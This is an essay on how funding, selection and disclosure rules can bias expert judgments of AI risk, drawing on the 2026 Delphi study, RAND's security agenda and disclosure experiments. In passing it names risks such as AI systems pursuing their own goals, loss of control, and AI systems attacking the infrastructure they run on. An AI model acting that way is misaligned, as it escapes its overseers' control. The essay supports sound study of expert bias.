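Funding can bias a whole field even if funders don't influence the scientists they fund. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner modelled this process and called it industrial selection. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Scientists start out with varied views and methods. A company funds only those whose approach suits it, then leaves them alone. The funded scientists publish more, win promotion and gain influence over what others study, so their approach spreads.

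In research on drugs for irregular heartbeats, for example, pharmaceutical companies funded and promoted only scientists whose methods tended to find that the drugs were safe and effective. Many of these scientists became prominent because of the money, and the companies did not need to ask any of them to change a result.

A simple version of the model shows how quickly selection can work. Suppose a field has two camps of 100 researchers each, and every researcher trains successors who keep the teacher's views. Researchers in the unfunded camp train one successor each, while a funder pays for those in the other camp to train two. The funded camp then makes up 67% of the next generation (200 of 300 researchers) and 80% of the one after that (400 of 500), even though no researcher has changed their mind.

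The result depends heavily on how many students keep their teachers' views, and a field in which students often disagree with their teachers is much harder to capture. If a fifth of the funded camp's students switched to the other camp in each generation, and nobody switched the other way, the funded camp's share would rise from 50% to 53% and then 56%, and it would never pass 60%.

This model weakens a common defence of funded experts, that they held their views before they were funded. Even if this is true of every one of them, the funder's preferences would still partly determine how many such experts there are.

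Bak-Coleman and colleagues think this is already happening in research on technology. They cite a collaboration with academics in which Meta picked two lead researchers who already had ties to the company. The leads could choose their team, but only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. The independent observer called it "independence by permission". The researchers got data that their competitors couldn't, which helps a career as much as a grant does.

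Companies can also select by removing people. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Google fired Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract work on the problems of large language models. Google has said she resigned. Either way, her departure made Google's research staff slightly less critical on average without changing her opinion.

The article argues from cases like these and does not measure how much selection has shifted the field. The later audit of social media papers measured company ties, but either industrial selection or influence could have produced the uneven pattern it found.

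The model fits philanthropic funding well in some ways. It requires only a funder with consistent preferences and some control over who gets trained, whatever the funder's motives. Coefficient Giving, which pays for courses and fellowships, fits this description, and the foundations behind Humanity AI could enlarge their own camp in the same way.

The comparison with drug industry funding is weaker in other ways. A drug company wants a particular answer, while a foundation that funds work on controlling AI chooses a question, and its grantees could conclude that AI is easy to control. Choosing the question still affects which risks experts rank highest, since few people spend a career on a risk they consider minor.

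The advantage also depends on what the other camp's funders do. If they paid for two successors each as well, the split would stay at 50–50. AI companies, governments and universities train far more AI researchers than philanthropists do, so philanthropic selection should have a large effect among nonprofit safety researchers and a much smaller one across AI as a whole. This may be one reason why so few researchers in the University College London survey named extinction.

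Selection by training successors is also slow. No funder could have trained a new generation of researchers in one year, yet the median estimate of extinction risk in AI Impacts' surveys doubled between 2023 and 2024. Either many researchers changed their minds, perhaps because of progress in AI, or a different mix of people answered the survey.

Patient outcomes can correct bias in medicine, but research on extinction risk from AI has less useful feedback. If funders have selected researchers who fear extinction too much, decades of safety might eventually count against those researchers' views, although they could credit their own precautions. If funders have selected researchers who fear it too little, the correction could come too late to be useful.

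### The same people before and after funding

We can separate influence from selection by asking the same people about their priorities before and after they get a job or grant, and comparing their answers with those of people who didn't get one. Suppose researchers survey a large group of AI experts twice, three years apart, and between the surveys some of the experts receive grants from foundations concerned with extinction.

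| Share ranking existential risk first | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future grantees | 70% | 80% | +10 points |
| Others | 40% | 45% | +5 points |
| Gap | 30 points | 35 points | +5 points |

A survey held only at the end would find a 35-point gap, but 30 of those points existed before the foundations made any grants, so they come from selection or a common cause. A critic who saw only that survey might attribute the whole gap to the foundations, when only the other 5 points are possible influence. The grantees moved by 10 points, but people without grants moved by 5 over the same period, perhaps because of alarming news that the grantees presumably heard too.

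This is only a possible effect because the calculation assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the grants. But people already immersed in the subject might react more strongly to the same events.

However, 5 points may understate the effect. Before the grants, 30% of the future grantees and 60% of the comparison group did not rank extinction first. Among these people, a third of the grantees and a twelfth of the comparison group later did so, assuming nobody moved away from that ranking. That makes the grantees four times as likely to adopt it. The grantees may also have persuaded some people without grants, in which case part of the comparison group's 5-point rise is an indirect effect of the grants.

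This test can't detect people who adopt a view in order to win a grant. Suppose Petra, the hypothetical extinction researcher, ranked fraud first as a student. She noticed that money was available for work on extinction, read about the subject with the money in mind, and ranked extinction first by the time she applied. Whether she was sincere or pretending, the first survey would count her among the 70%. Her answer wouldn't change afterwards, so she would look like a clear case of selection.

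If 10 of the 70 points came from people like this, only 60% of the future grantees would have ranked extinction first if the foundations had not existed. Influence would then account for 15 points of the final gap, three times the test's estimate. To detect this influence, researchers would have to survey a group such as all new doctoral students in machine learning before they knew which grants were available, then follow them for years. Most would never apply for such a grant, so the study would need to be very large.

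Even the simpler version would need more than 400 people in each group to detect a 5-point effect reliably. With 100 experts in each group, the margin of error on the 5-point estimate would be about 7 points either way, so the data would be compatible with no influence or with a 12-point effect. Recruiting more than 400 per group would be hard in a field as small as AI safety, but feasible for comparing academics who move to AI companies with those who stay.

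Amodei's early writing and the statements of people who resigned from AI companies can be used to compare views before and after a change of affiliation, but there is seldom a similar person who didn't move to serve as a control. A funder could get better evidence by asking all applicants to rank the main AI risks when they apply and again a few years later, whether or not they were funded. Someone other than the funder would have to collect the answers, because applicants would otherwise tailor them to please the funder.

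### Applicants on either side of the line

Another approach compares applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly lost. Suppose a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and accepts everyone with at least 70. An applicant who scored 71 probably has very similar abilities and opinions to one who scored 69, and it was mostly luck which of them got the fellowship. If, five years later, 80% of those narrowly accepted and 72% of those narrowly rejected rank extinction first, the fellowship probably caused most of the 8-point difference.

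This design comes close to the random assignment that Murrie and colleagues used, and it relies on scores that many funders must already have. A survey before the decision would help but isn't required. Funders could improve the design by drawing lots among applicants they can't choose between, which would also save them from deliberating over the last few places.

Comparing applicants just above and below the funding line can mislead if the selection committee discusses borderline cases and picks the more committed people, since the two groups would then differ from the start. Some rejected applicants will find similar funding elsewhere, which makes the effect of funding look smaller than it is. Others may turn against a field that rejected them, which makes it look larger. With 25 people on each side of the line, the margin of error would be about 24 points, so several programmes would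 have to pool many years of decisions.

It also measures only the effect of receiving a grant. Petra changed her mind before she applied, and a rejected applicant may have done the same, so the two groups would still look alike. The result applies only to borderline applicants. A strong applicant who would have been accepted anywhere may be harder to sway, or may already be so committed that there is nothing left to change.

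### Private and public answers

If funding changes what experts say without changing what they believe, their private answers should differ from their public ones. Researchers could ask experts to rank AI risks anonymously, then compare the group's answers with the rankings in their papers, talks and signed statements. Grantees of foundations concerned with extinction would show this kind of influence if more of them ranked extinction first in public than in private.

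Experts in a small field may not trust a promise of anonymity, particularly if the survey asks for their employer and years of experience. An old survey technique can help. Each grantee tosses a coin before answering the question "Is the risk you privately worry about most different from the one your funder works on?" Those who get heads answer yes regardless of the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly, so nobody can tell whether a particular yes is true.

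If 120 of 200 grantees say yes, about 100 of those answers came from people whose coin toss required a yes. The other 20 came from the roughly 100 people who answered honestly, so about 20% of grantees privately disagree with their funder's priority. Protecting respondents this way makes the estimate less precise, with a margin of error here of about 14 points either way. Some of the disagreement may also be ordinary, since many academics work on one problem while worrying more about another, so researchers would need to put the same kind of question to people with other funders. The test will also miss anyone whose belief has changed to match the funder's.

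### How far arguments move AI experts

Field's reading experiment was also a before-and-after test, but it tested the effect of arguments rather than jobs or grants. Participants rated the same statements about AI before and after reading. Besides Stuart Russell's text and the baseline magazine article, Field used an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mainly about the dangers of technologies other than AI, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

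The small shifts that followed were towards more concern about catastrophic risks, but they could have been due to chance. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. One reader objected that the text extrapolated naively from a graph, and another complained of a lack of evidence.

With only about 22 people for each text, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Field also didn't check whether opinions changed later, after people had time to think. But the result agrees with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where discussion also changed little. If experts' general views on AI risk are this stable, a funder is less likely to change them quickly, and selection becomes a more likely explanation for differences between groups. Working for years alongside people who share a view could still change experts' opinions in ways a short reading can't.

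The forensic experts changed their judgments much more easily. They were scoring offenders they had never heard of, while Field's participants had probably been forming opinions about AI for years. A new client may therefore not change an expert's overall ranking of AI risks much, but may more easily change her assessment of an unfamiliar system.

Researchers could test this by copying Murrie and colleagues' design. They would pay AI experts to assess the same unpublished report on a new model, and tell each one, at random, that the client was an AI company, a nonprofit worried about extinction, a civil rights group or a defence ministry. Each expert would rate and rank the model's main risks. The experiment would cost much less than following people for ten years, and it would treat every camp the same way. It would require deceiving the participants, as the original did, and a community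 this small might find out before the study ended.

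## Disclosure rules and the design of expert panels

Governments and funders need advice on AI risk now, from experts who already have employers, grants and shares. They can ask these experts to disclose their ties, and they can choose panel members and combine their answers so that no single kind of tie determines the result.

### The 272-expert Delphi study

The June 2026 Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is a good test case because its organisers, at MIT and the University of Queensland, published a lot about how they ran it. In September 2025 they asked experts to rate 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems pursuing goals of their own. The experts could revise their ratings in two more rounds, in October and November. Of the 272 people who took part, 214 finished all three rounds.

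For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). An expert who gave 10 points to each of the two lowest levels, 30 to each of the next two and 20 to catastrophic would have an average severity of 3.4. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy, so it covered much more than extinction. The table shows the risks that scored highest assuming governments and companies do nothing beyond what they already do.

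| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Experts in this risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 84 |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 71 |

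The order of these five risks means very little, because their averages differ by only 0.05. University staff made up 45% of the panellists who named a type of employer. If they had rated false information 0.2 points higher, its average would have risen by about 0.09, putting it first.

Only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity. The organisers also asked all 272 panellists to choose the three risks that concerned them most, which is closer to a measure of risk priority. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation campaigns (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared reality (21.6% each). Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five for severity, as rated by their own specialists, but not in the top five concerns of the whole panel. The organisers suspect that people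 who study a risk may worry about it more than others do, but the two lists could also differ because severity and concern are different questions.

### Who joined the panel

The organisers recruited through four channels. They emailed people from a database they had built from conference attendees, authors and referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, posted a public form for volunteers, and approached people through professional networks. They could track responses only for the first two channels, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. Up to 109 panellists (40% of the total) may have come through the other two, for which nobody can calculate a response rate. Nonresponse bias could therefore have affected the panel in ways that can't be judged from the 20% response rate.

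Experts needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as at a safety organisation or policy think tank, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Of the 272 experts, 269 met the first condition. The requirement excludes people who know little about the subject, but also most people who think the subject is overblown, since few of them would spend two years working on it.

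The supplement lists the type of organisation for 227 panellists.

| Type of organisation | Panellists | Share of the 227 |
|---|---|---|
| University | 102 | 44.9% |
| Other research organisation | 54 | 23.8% |
| Other company | 30 | 13.2% |
| Other organisation | 20 | 8.8% |
| Government | 12 | 5.3% |
| Frontier AI company | 9 | 4.0% |

The remaining 45 panellists have no employer type listed. The categories also combine people with very different ties. For example, the study's co-authors include staff of MIRI and of RAND, and both could count as "other research organisations". Like the University College London survey, the table doesn't show who funds the university staff.

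Neither the paper nor its supplement compares ratings by employer type. Its results website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, breaks down results by sector and role, but these are the sectors and roles that the experts judged vulnerable or responsible, not the ones they work in. The organisers have made their data public, so anyone could make the comparison if the files record each panellist's type of employer.

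Such a comparison would reveal little about frontier companies. Since 44% of the panel claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities, about four of the nine frontier company staff probably rated that risk. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by about 0.8 points, the average of four ratings has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, which is 16 times the gap between the first and fifth risks. Comparing universities with other research organisations would be more useful, because about 45 and 24 people respectively would have rated the same risk, and a gap of half a point would probably be detectable.

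### A bank's money and anonymous answers

Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study. The organisers write that the bank reviewed the design but did not influence how they collected, analysed, interpreted or reported the data. Two co-authors, Maziya Sarangpurwala and Michael Stern, list the bank as their employer. Many co-authors were panellists, but the paper doesn't say whether these two were.

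Two co-authors connected to a bank could hardly have swung a panel of 272. A critic could easily point out that the panel assigned the highest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, which might suit a bank because banks use AI systems that other companies build. But plenty of experts with no connection to a bank would say the same, and the panel also rated finance among the three most vulnerable sectors, which could lead to more regulation of banks as easily as more sympathy for them. The design review matters more, because a funder who sees the questions in advance could influence what the study asks. The organisers deserve credit for disclosing the review.

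Besides the bank, Coefficient Giving had a connection to the Delphi study. It gave a grant for the AI risk repository, the source of the study's 24 risks, so anyone tracing the study's funding would also have to look up that grant.

The core team declares no competing interests. The only disclosure for everyone else is one general sentence stating that some co-authors who served as panellists may hold positions in organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. The organisers argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting only totals limits how much these interests could influence the results.

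Anonymity would let Petra, the hypothetical extinction researcher, admit that she worries more about fraud than extinction. But it would also make it easier for her to favour her funder's priorities if she wanted to, because nobody could ask her to defend her numbers. Reporting only totals hides individual interests but doesn't remove their effect on the average, so if 60% of a panel leans the same way, the average will lean that way too.

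The Delphi method could also amplify any imbalance in the mix of people the organisers recruited. In the later rounds, panellists saw charts of everyone's answers and all the comments, with an AI-written summary. An expert whose view was rare on the panel would have seen it outnumbered twice before giving her final rating. Good arguments may well have persuaded her, but she would have read more arguments from the larger group.

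The study's definition of consensus can hide disagreement from a small group. For ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, the organisers declared consensus when at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and more than a set share matched it exactly (60% according to the main text, 50% according to the supplement). The 9 frontier company staff and 12 government staff together make up 9.3% of the 227 panellists with a listed employer. If they made up the same share of those rating a question, they could all strongly disagree that AI developers are primarily responsible for a risk, and the study could still report a consensus that developers are.

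Other researchers already treat the panel's answers as a standard. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares 684 US federal documents on AI with the experts' vulnerability ratings for 14 sectors. Hung and colleagues found that finance and healthcare get less attention than their ratings would suggest, but they warn that this doesn't prove a lack of regulation, since general laws may already cover these sectors. Their abstract describes the source of the ratings only as "272 experts" and doesn't say who those experts work for.

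### What disclosure does to advice

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosing people's ties, whatever else it does.

The best-known evidence against relying on disclosure comes from an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Advisers estimated the value of a jar of coins and passed their estimates to other participants, who then made their own guesses. The experimenters paid the guessers for accuracy but paid some advisers more when the guesser's guess was higher, which gave those advisers a conflict of interest.

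These advisers exaggerated, and they exaggerated much more when the guessers knew about the conflict. The guessers expected some bias but badly underestimated it, so disclosure left them worse off, according to an account of the experiment in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021). For example, suppose a jar holds $15. If the conflict is secret, the adviser says $20 and the slightly sceptical guesser says $19. If the conflict is public, the adviser says $25, and the guesser takes off $4 and says $21. Her guess is further from the truth even though she discounted the advice more.

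Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the audience to discount their advice, and may also feel morally entitled to do so once they have given a warning. In a doctoral dissertation with the same title as the paper, Cain compares disclosure to telling the audience to cover its ears, which encourages the adviser to "yell even louder".

Cain argues that disclosure works only if listeners can estimate how much a tie has shifted the advice, can correct for it, and aren't harmed by the disclosure itself. The first condition is hard to meet for AI risk. If an expert discloses a grant, readers learn which way it might have shifted her view but not how far, and it may have had no effect if she held that view before she applied. Cain adds that people have trouble ignoring information even when they know it is unreliable, and that many patients who accept that doctors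 in general have conflicts can't imagine that their own doctor is affected. Similarly, a reader might discount every philanthropically funded expert except one she already follows and likes.

The same team's follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), found that advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest, and Sunita Sah found the same in a 2019 direct replication of its main study. Both studies found little or no evidence that disclosure changed how people responded to the advice, including how accurate they were. The evidence that disclosure makes advisers exaggerate is therefore better than the evidence that it harms the people they advise.

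*Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) reports that disclosure can reduce or increase advisers' bias, depending on whether they think their situation calls for putting clients or themselves first. Disclosure reminds them of whichever norm they believe applies. If this extends to AI, declaring her funding in a journal might make a scientist more careful, while a company's lobbyist might feel free to argue as hard as he likes after declaring his.

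Giving advisers a reputation to protect doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* points out that advisers in the 2005 experiment had nothing to lose by exaggerating, so it tested advisers whose reputations affected whether people chose them again. These advisers showed little sign of self-serving bias without disclosure, but with disclosure they gave biased advice that was difficult to detect. When advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest, most chose to have one, and the people they advised did not avoid them.

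Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain report six experiments in which people trusted advice less after learning of the adviser's conflict of interest but could feel more pressure to follow it. They now knew what the adviser wanted, and refusing the advice would mean denying it to them. That pressure is probably weaker for readers of a published report, because they never meet the experts.

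Requiring people to disclose their ties can change which ties they choose to have. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research on US states that require drug companies' payments to doctors to be made public. Payments fell among doctors who accepted less than $100 but rose among those who accepted more. Cain warns that disclosure rules can also encourage people to arrange their affairs so that the rules don't apply. An AI company that would have to declare a grant to a researcher could instead give her early access to a model, which many disclosure forms wouldn't cover.

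These experiments differ from expert debate about AI in two ways. The advisers knew which answer would earn them more money, while an AI company can profit from either calm or alarm. The guessers had only the adviser's word and perhaps a glimpse of the jar, while anyone can criticise a published argument about AI risk. The experiments also tested only how disclosure affects advisers and the people they advise, but third parties use disclosures too. A researcher can compare the conclusions of people with and without a tie, and an organiser can notice that half of a panel has the same donor. Bak-Coleman and colleagues needed records of social media researchers' ties to measure how often those ties went undisclosed. Disclosure therefore seems more useful as data for people studying a whole panel than as a warning to someone reading one expert's opinion.

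### RAND's itemised disclosures

The conflict-of-interest statement in *AI Security Priorities*, RAND's July 2026 research agenda, is a much better source of such data than the Delphi study's general sentence because it lists which recommendations could make money for which authors. Three authors work for Irregular, a security-testing company, and two of them own shares in it. The statement names the auditing protocols that could bring Irregular business and other recommendations that match its services, such as specifications for "red-teaming" (simulated attacks on a system). It adds that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop behind the rankings. A fourth author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents, and the statement also lists the recommendations that would help his company.

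A reader can use this list to check the results in a few minutes. More than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts helped score the priorities. Of the ten that scored as most important, two match Irregular's business (partnerships between government and industry, and auditing protocols) and three match Watertight's (permissions for AI agents, formal verification of security, and risk management for agents). So half of the top ten could enlarge a market in which an author has a stake.

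This overlap doesn't show that the ranking is biased, because people who start security companies tend to pick problems they think are important, and we would expect some overlap even if the scoring was fair. It does help reviewers decide where to look for bias. RAND gave its peer reviewers the disclosures before they read the paper and required them to declare their own ties. It also asked them whether the method could systematically favour the authors with conflicts and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

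However, the statement has no entry for Nicole Nichols of Palo Alto Networks, a large security company that could also gain from more spending on AI security. It also omits Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, although one of the agenda's priorities, research on AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on, is close to what Redwood studies. A recommendation can attract grants as well as customers, and Coefficient Giving is one of Redwood's funders. If Irregular's sales are worth declaring, so is Redwood's funding. A rule that covers only commercial interests will make philanthropically funded experts look independent.

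### Rules of official panels

Official panels usually combine disclosure with limits on who may take part. The table compares the formal rules of two new AI panels and two much older systems in health.

| Panel | Who must disclose | Who faces limits |
|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel on AI | Every expert, in a public declaration | People who are not independent of AI providers cannot join |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Every member | UN employees cannot join, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation |
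| International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) | Every participant | People with a conflict of interest may advise but not help decide the result |
| US drug advisory committees | Every member, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | People with a financial interest cannot take part unless the agency grants a waiver |

Article 68 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires members of the EU's scientific panel to be independent of AI providers but does not mention other funders. An Anthropic employee therefore can't join, but a researcher funded by Coefficient Giving or a defence ministry could be eligible after declaring the grants. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution limits how many of the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI can come from one institution, but members from different institutions could still share a donor.

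For the *International AI Safety Report*, governments nominate an advisory panel, researchers write the text, and companies have commented on drafts as outside reviewers. This separation lets the writers learn from company staff without giving companies control of the wording, but it doesn't address the writers' own grants and friendships.

IARC, which assesses whether substances cause cancer, uses roles in a similar way. An "invited specialist" has important knowledge and a conflict of interest, and may take part in discussions but not in the final evaluation. The rule covers advocacy groups as well as industry. When IARC evaluated the weedkiller glyphosate in 2015, one invited specialist drew a part-time salary from the Environmental Defense Fund. An equivalent rule for AI would treat a salary from a group that campaigns on extinction risk the same as a salary from OpenAI.

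The FDA's committees provide the best evidence about what happens when people with conflicts vote. In February 2005 a committee of 32 advisers considered three painkillers that had been linked to heart attacks. *The New York Times* reported that ten of the advisers had consulted for the drugs' makers. Those ten voted 9 to 1 to let Vioxx return to the market, and the full committee voted 17 to 15 in favour. Without them, the committee would have voted 14 to 8 against.

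That meeting was unusual. Lurie and colleagues (2006, *JAMA*) studied 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees between 2001 and 2004. Members often disclosed conflicts and rarely stepped aside, but removing everyone with a conflict would not have changed the outcome of any of the votes studied. These findings suggest that conflicts matter most when a panel is almost evenly split, as with the top five risks in the Delphi study.

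### Reweighting a panel

An organiser can also correct a lopsided panel after the survey is over. Post-stratification means reweighting answers so that each group counts in a chosen proportion. Suppose a panel rates the severity of losing control of AI from 1 to 5. It has 60 nonprofit safety researchers, who give an average of 4.2, 20 academics, who give 3.0, and 20 company staff, who give 2.8. The panel's average is

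(60 × 4.2 + 20 × 3.0 + 20 × 2.8) / 100 = 3.68

Now suppose the organiser decides that the groups should count as 20, 60 and 20. Each safety researcher then counts as a third of a person, each academic as three people, and each company employee as one. The average becomes

(20 × 4.2 + 60 × 3.0 + 20 × 2.8) / 100 = 3.20

The ranking of risks could change even though nobody has changed an answer. If all three groups rated discrimination 3.4, loss of control would rank above it on the first calculation and below it on the second. If academics and company staff have equal weight, loss of control ranks first whenever safety researchers have more than about 38% of the total weight.

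Pollsters use the same method for elections, but they have a census that shows how many voters are young or live in cities. There is no census of AI experts, and having one would not solve the problem. If every person who works on AI counted equally, company engineers would have most of the weight, including many who have never thought about extinction. Weighting by publications would favour academics, since companies and small nonprofits publish much of their work elsewhere. Giving each group a third of the weight treats them as rival parties and yields an average of 3.33. Weighting people by how much they know about the risk sounds best, but safety researchers would say they know the most, and company staff would say that only they have used the newest models. Facts can't settle which weighting is right, because each depends on a different view of whose judgment should count.

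The organiser can at least show how much the choice of weights matters. In this example, the average for loss of control must lie between 2.8 and 4.2 under any weighting. If discrimination had scored 4.5 in every group, it would rank above loss of control whatever the weights.

Reweighting also makes a survey less precise. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example it is 100² / (60 × 1/9 + 20 × 9 + 20 × 1), or about 48, so the reweighted panel of 100 is about as precise as an unweighted panel of 48. In the Delphi study, the nine frontier company staff would each have to count as more than six people to make up a quarter of the panel.

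Weights also cannot repair a group that was badly chosen. If the 20 academics came from a workshop on catastrophic risk, tripling their weight would triple the influence of the people that workshop invited. The Delphi study suggests reweighting to make future studies more representative, which could help with imbalances between groups but not with poor selection within a group.

### Quotas, separate results and recusal

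Quotas set the proportions before anyone answers. They avoid the loss of precision from reweighting and make the organiser look for people outside her own circle. But she still has to choose the categories and the shares, so she faces the same unanswerable question earlier. A quota by employer can also fail as the UN's limit could, if the university seats all go to people with grants from the same foundation. Asking about each expert's largest funder as well as their employer would help. In small categories, quotas can lower the standard, since an organiser who must fill ten seats with frontier company staff may have to accept whoever gets permission to come.

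Publishing results by affiliation requires no choice of weights. If the organiser in the example reported 4.2, 3.0 and 2.8 alongside the overall average of 3.68, readers could apply their own weights and see that the groups disagree. This is probably the easiest improvement most surveys of AI experts could make, and the Delphi study's organisers could make it with answers they already have. The main drawback is the risk to anonymity. If a panel has only nine frontier company staff, a colleague might guess who gave the one extreme rating, especially if the organisers also published gender and region. An organiser can combine small groups, for example by adding the 30 staff of other companies to the nine, although that mixes people with different interests.

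Dropping one group at a time shows whether a conclusion depends on any single group. In the example, the average for loss of control rises to 3.85 without the academics and 3.90 without the company staff, but falls to 2.90 without the safety researchers. Loss of control therefore ranks above discrimination, which averages 3.4, only if the safety researchers are on the panel. This doesn't prove that their funders produced the result, because the numbers would look the same if the safety researchers were right and had noticed a danger before everyone else. Most of the FDA votes didn't depend on the members with conflicts. When a result does depend on one group, that group's arguments deserve a closer look.

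Exclusion is the strictest remedy, and organisers can easily apply it unevenly. Suppose the organiser removes everyone with a tie to a company. The 20 company staff leave, as do about 12 academics if 58% of the academics have had corporate grants, as in Abdalla and Abdalla's sample of AI professors whose funding was known. The panel shrinks to 68 people, and if the remaining academics still average 3.0, its average rises from 3.68 to about 4.06. The organiser would have removed corporate influence but strengthened philanthropic influence. If she then removed everyone with philanthropic funding, she would also lose nearly all the safety researchers and might have a handful of academics left.

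Excluding people with conflicts of interest also deprives a panel of knowledge. Staff at frontier AI companies have seen models that outsiders haven't, and can tell a panel which safeguards their employers actually use. Safety researchers at nonprofits know the arguments about loss of control better than most academics do. A panel without either group would avoid the most obvious conflicts but know much less about the systems it was judging.

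Recusal keeps some of this knowledge, because the expert steps aside only from decisions in which she has a stake. In RAND's agenda, Irregular's staff could have explained how red-teaming works and let others decide how important it is. In the Delphi study, frontier company staff could have rated the severity of every risk but not who is responsible for preventing them. Recusal works well for narrow questions with an obvious beneficiary, but less well for ranking risks, because risks compete for attention. If Petra stepped aside from rating extinction but still rated fraud and discrimination, low ratings for those two would improve extinction's rank just as much as a high rating for extinction.

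IARC's compromise may suit this problem better. People with strong ties would submit written evidence for their own rankings and answer questions. A smaller group with weaker ties would hear from all of them and then rank the risks. That group would probably know less, and its members would need to be good at judging other people's arguments. The organiser would also have to decide which ties count as weak, and apply the same test to a foundation grant, a defence contract and a shareholding.
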